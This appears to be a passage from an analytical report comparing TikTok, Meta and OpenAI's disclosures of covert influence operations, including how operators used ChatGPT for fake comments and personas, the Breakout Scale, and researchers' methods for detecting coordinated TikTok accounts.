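TikTok and Meta see the accounts on their services, the devices and connections used to run them, and the people who follow them, but they normally can't see how an operator made a video or what the operator had planned. OpenAI sees what operators asked ChatGPT for and what they got back. It doesn't see who viewed the results, so its investigators have to search other companies' platforms for material that its models produced.

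The prompts described in OpenAI's reports can reveal what operators intend. In *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), a user whose account likely originated in China referred to the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. In *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), operators asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge around the hashtag #MyImmigrantStory. It wrote a script and suggested music, and OpenAI later found the finished post on TikTok.

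OpenAI can no longer observe operators' AI use once they switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes one Chinese operator who did this. OpenAI's bans also leave the operators' social media accounts in place. The Philippine news site Philstar.com found part of the "Nine–emdash Line" network still running on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

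In August 2026, both companies described the same Russian operation, which promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community that claimed to be in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of it. OpenAI also found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work.

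Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the operators invented analysts and former officials on Facebook and Instagram, gave them AI-generated profile photos, and posted videos of these nonexistent people speaking to the camera. Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages, which had about 400 followers and had spent around $6,400 on advertising. It began its investigation after OpenAI shared information. OpenAI does not mention the synthetic presenters, perhaps because the operators made them with another tool. Meta says the operation also used TikTok but doesn't describe what it did there.

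### Schedules and level of detail

Meta has been publishing less often, while TikTok has gone from quarterly to monthly reports. Meta's list of its reports shows monthly editions from early 2020 to early 2022, then quarterly ones until May 2025. In August 2025 Meta announced a change of format. The next report came out that December, followed by reports in March and August 2026, and Meta now calls the series semiannual.

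OpenAI has no fixed schedule for its reports. It published collections of cases four months apart, in June and October 2025 and in February and June 2026. In August 2026 it published the report on the single Russian campaign.

| | TikTok | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Monthly | Every six months | Irregular, several times a year |
| Networks covered | 22 with a European connection in 2025 | 12 with account counts in August 2026 | Two in June 2026, one in August |
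| Attribution | Country of operation, rarely an organisation | Country, and a named organisation for 3 of the 12 | Likely country, with a statement of what it can't establish |
| Evidence of AI use | A phrase in 3 of the 22 entries | Some AI use in every network, details for 8 of the 12 | Descriptions of prompts, examples of outputs |
| Sample posts | None | Screenshots for some networks | Screenshots |
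| Technical indicators | None | Shared on GitHub, a site for publishing code and data | Names of some websites and channels |
| Measures of impact | Followers | Followers and advertising spending | Visible likes, views and followers, plus a rating |

Meta's attributions differ most clearly from TikTok's in its Russian cases, where Meta named the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. Meta attributed the other nine networks only to "individuals" or "actors" in a country, which is much closer to TikTok's "operated from".

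Meta found generative AI in all 12 networks it described in August 2026, whereas TikTok mentioned it in about one in seven of its European entries for 2025. The periods and platforms differ, but differences in how operators use AI probably don't explain a gap this large. Meta looked for AI use and reported it as a finding, while TikTok mentions it in passing. Meta's account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain what the AI was for in four of the networks.

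Meta's older reports were shorter. Its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) gave about a page each to networks from China, Iran and Romania. The Chinese operators used AI-generated personas to promote Beijing's views in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, according to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*. The Iranian operators posed as female journalists, and the Romanian operators tried to send users to outside websites. The report still had an appendix of threat indicators, such as web addresses, that let other investigators look for the same operators.

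TikTok may withhold such details because operators could learn how TikTok detected them, and because a published list could expose someone whose account it had removed by mistake. Meta publishes indicators despite facing the same risks.

Meta's reports give follower counts for the networks but not the number of people who saw their posts, so Antipov's objection to TikTok's reports also applies to Meta's. For five networks, Meta states how much the operators spent on advertising, from about $100 to $27,600, but these figures don't measure what the operators achieved.

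NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests platforms by buying fake engagement, found that TikTok was the only platform to respond directly to its experiment and to publish detailed information on influence operations during the period it studied. None of the comments the centre bought appeared on TikTok, while more than it had ordered appeared on Instagram.

### The 284 accounts of 2023

Companies often find networks through each other's disclosures. The operation that Meta linked to Chinese law enforcement in August 2023 used more than 50 websites, including TikTok, according to Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest it's taken down* (2023). After Meta's disclosure and questions from the Guardian, TikTok removed 284 accounts.

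These accounts are hard to find in TikTok's own figures. Its table for July to September 2023 lists only one network that operated from China. That network had 636 accounts and 29,757 followers, and its operators posted pro-China material on several platforms. This fits the operation Meta reported, and the 284 accounts could be among the 636. But TikTok labelled the source "Internal", which would mean that neither Meta nor the Guardian had a role. It used a mixed label, "Internal/External", in the same table for the Russian network that targeted Ukraine's defence minister.

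TikTok may have found the larger network before Meta's announcement, or counted the 284 accounts elsewhere, such as in a later quarter. Without account names, nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

### Operation Sneer Review

OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) best illustrates what a model company can add. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, likely of Chinese origin, whose users were mass-producing social media comments in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu. Many of the comments appeared on TikTok and X.

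The operators would post from a main account, often one they had apparently created for that single post, and then reply from other accounts to make it look like the start of a real conversation. For one TikTok video about the closure of the US aid agency USAID, ChatGPT had written the subtitles, the channel's name and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. The commenters' screen names often did not fit their posts. For example, one account with a Korean name commented in Urdu.

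OpenAI traced three main subjects:

- A Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments and then a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash.
- Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. An account posted a video falsely accusing her of appearing in a pornographic film, and the operators generated hundreds of comments about it.
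- The closure of USAID, which some comments praised and others criticised.

The users also had ChatGPT draft what appear to be internal performance reviews, including one describing how they had set up and run the operation. TikTok would be unlikely to find such a document by examining accounts. One user claimed to work for China's propaganda department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this and did not attribute the operation to the department.

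OpenAI's description also omits the number of TikTok accounts involved and their total following, which a TikTok entry would include. TikTok could have checked whether the accounts shared devices, while OpenAI had to connect them through the text they posted.

It is unclear whether TikTok reported the Sneer Review network. The one Chinese network in TikTok's EU filing for the first half of 2025 doesn't match, because its accounts praised China to Chinese speakers. Sneer Review mainly concerned Taiwan, Pakistan and the United States, so it would not obviously belong in an EU filing. An entry for it in TikTok's worldwide reports would be hard to recognize, because OpenAI identifies the operation by its posts and TikTok publishes none.

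### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level framework from the Brookings Institution that measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts its operators control. Category One operations are active on one platform and don't reach real communities. Category Two operations typically appear on several platforms but still don't reach real communities, while Category Three operations reach real users on several platforms. The higher categories are for operations that spread to mainstream media, that celebrities amplify, or that provoke a policy response or a call for violence.

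| Operation | OpenAI's rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | One | Posts on X with little or no engagement |
| "Nine–emdash Line" | Two | Several platforms, but replies often came only from the operators' own accounts |
| Sneer Review | Low end of Three | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos and about 10,000 views for a typical post by its main X account |
| Burke Institute | Low end of Three | Several platforms, and Telegram channels with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |

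The operators of Sneer Review wrote many of the comments themselves and may have produced the likes too. OpenAI would lower its rating of the operation if more evidence suggested that the likes were fake. TikTok is in a much better position to tell which of the 25,000 likes came from real people, but it doesn't publish this kind of assessment.

The scale measures spread, not persuasion, so a video that a million people watch and dismiss could rank above one that changes a few hundred votes in a local election. But it does separate operations that reached real people from those that reached mostly their own accounts, which account and follower counts can't do. TikTok's entries usually don't give readers enough information to work out a rating, which depends on where else the operation was active and who passed its posts on.

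### What outside researchers found on TikTok

Researchers without access to TikTok's internal data have found many suspicious accounts. The table applies TikTok's tests of coordination, deception and political purpose to three sets of findings. The classifications are inferences from public evidence, not decisions by TikTok.

| Accounts | Evidence of coordination | Evidence of deception | Purpose | Likely category |
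|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan protest accounts | Shared profile pictures and divided roles | Invented protest scenes, mostly unlabelled | Political | Probably an influence operation |
| US candidate clusters | Near-simultaneous, identical posts | Many accounts that may have had one operator | Political | Probably an influence operation |
| US merchandise and stock-market clusters | Duplicate videos | Impersonation in the stock-market cluster | Money | Spam |
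| 354 AI-driven accounts | Little between accounts | Much unlabelled AI content | Mainly money and attention | Mostly spam |

The Moldovan case most closely resembles an entry in TikTok's reports. DFRLab found at least 25 accounts, most of which had a profile picture showing the country's coat of arms and the label "Moldovan sovereigntists". Some accounts posted AI-generated videos of angry crowds and called for a protest on 25 March 2026, and others amplified these posts. Local influencers with a record of pro-Russian views then shared or copied the calls, but no protest took place.

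The accounts had 158,556 followers and more than 26.3 million interactions in total, including interactions with posts on other subjects. Three influencers appear to account for about 90% of the interactions. If they were openly expressing their own opinions, TikTok's influence policy wouldn't apply to them, however misleading the videos were. There is a stronger case that the anonymous accounts broke the policy, but proving it would take evidence of who ran them. Some posts disappeared after police and media exposed the network, and DFRLab could not tell whether TikTok or the operators had removed them.

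Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, searched more systematically. They analysed about 793,000 videos that 238,000 users had posted about the US presidential election in August and September 2024. Their method looks for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence:

1. Record each user's traces, such as the exact order of hashtags, the five-minute window in which a video appeared, or the websites it linked to.
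2. Weight each trace so that rare ones count for more. In the standard formula, the weight is *tf* × log(*N*/*n*), where *tf* is how often the user left the trace, *N* is the number of users and *n* is how many of them left it.
3. Compare every pair of users by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. A value of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common.
4. Keep only the users with the most and strongest links to other well-connected users. For hashtags, this was the top 2%.
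5. Inspect the remaining groups by hand.

For August, the hashtag comparison produced a group of 68 accounts in which every pair scored 1. All the usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, the videos carried the same watermark, and the accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voiceovers, in nine voices. The researchers suspect that the operators varied the voices to avoid detection.

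Another group promoted a film about a different candidate and linked to a page that collected names and email addresses. It grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September. Like the Spanish network with merchandise links that TikTok listed in 2022, it could have had a political purpose, a commercial one or both. The method also detected accounts that sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, accounts that copied stock-market videos, and a group that asked for donations for families in Gaza. Similar behaviour therefore suggests coordination but does not indicate a political motive.

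A fixed percentage cut-off will always flag some accounts, even in a sample of honest users, so much depends on the manual inspection. The researchers had no confirmed list of influence accounts to test against, so the error rate is unknown. TikTok had suspended only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts. It may have missed the others, or examined them and found that they were genuine supporters. In May 2026, Luceri and colleagues published a version that expanded the dataset to 1.35 million videos and added repeated speech as a signal. Shared use of TikTok's features for replying to or remixing videos remained a poor sign of coordination, since ordinary users do this all the time.

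The accounts with by far the largest audience are the least likely to appear in TikTok's influence reports. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) at AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, monitored 354 accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated material. They had drawn more than 4.5 billion views, an average of nearly 13 million each. One account posted 70 times in one day. The researchers describe such heavy posting as a way to test what the recommendation system will promote, with money and attention as the main incentives.

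Some of the accounts presented invented events as news or spread hostility towards immigrants. But an account that publishes such posts only for profit doesn't meet TikTok's test of political purpose. The researchers found the accounts through TikTok's recommendations, which favour successful accounts, so a typical AI spam account probably has a much smaller audience than these.
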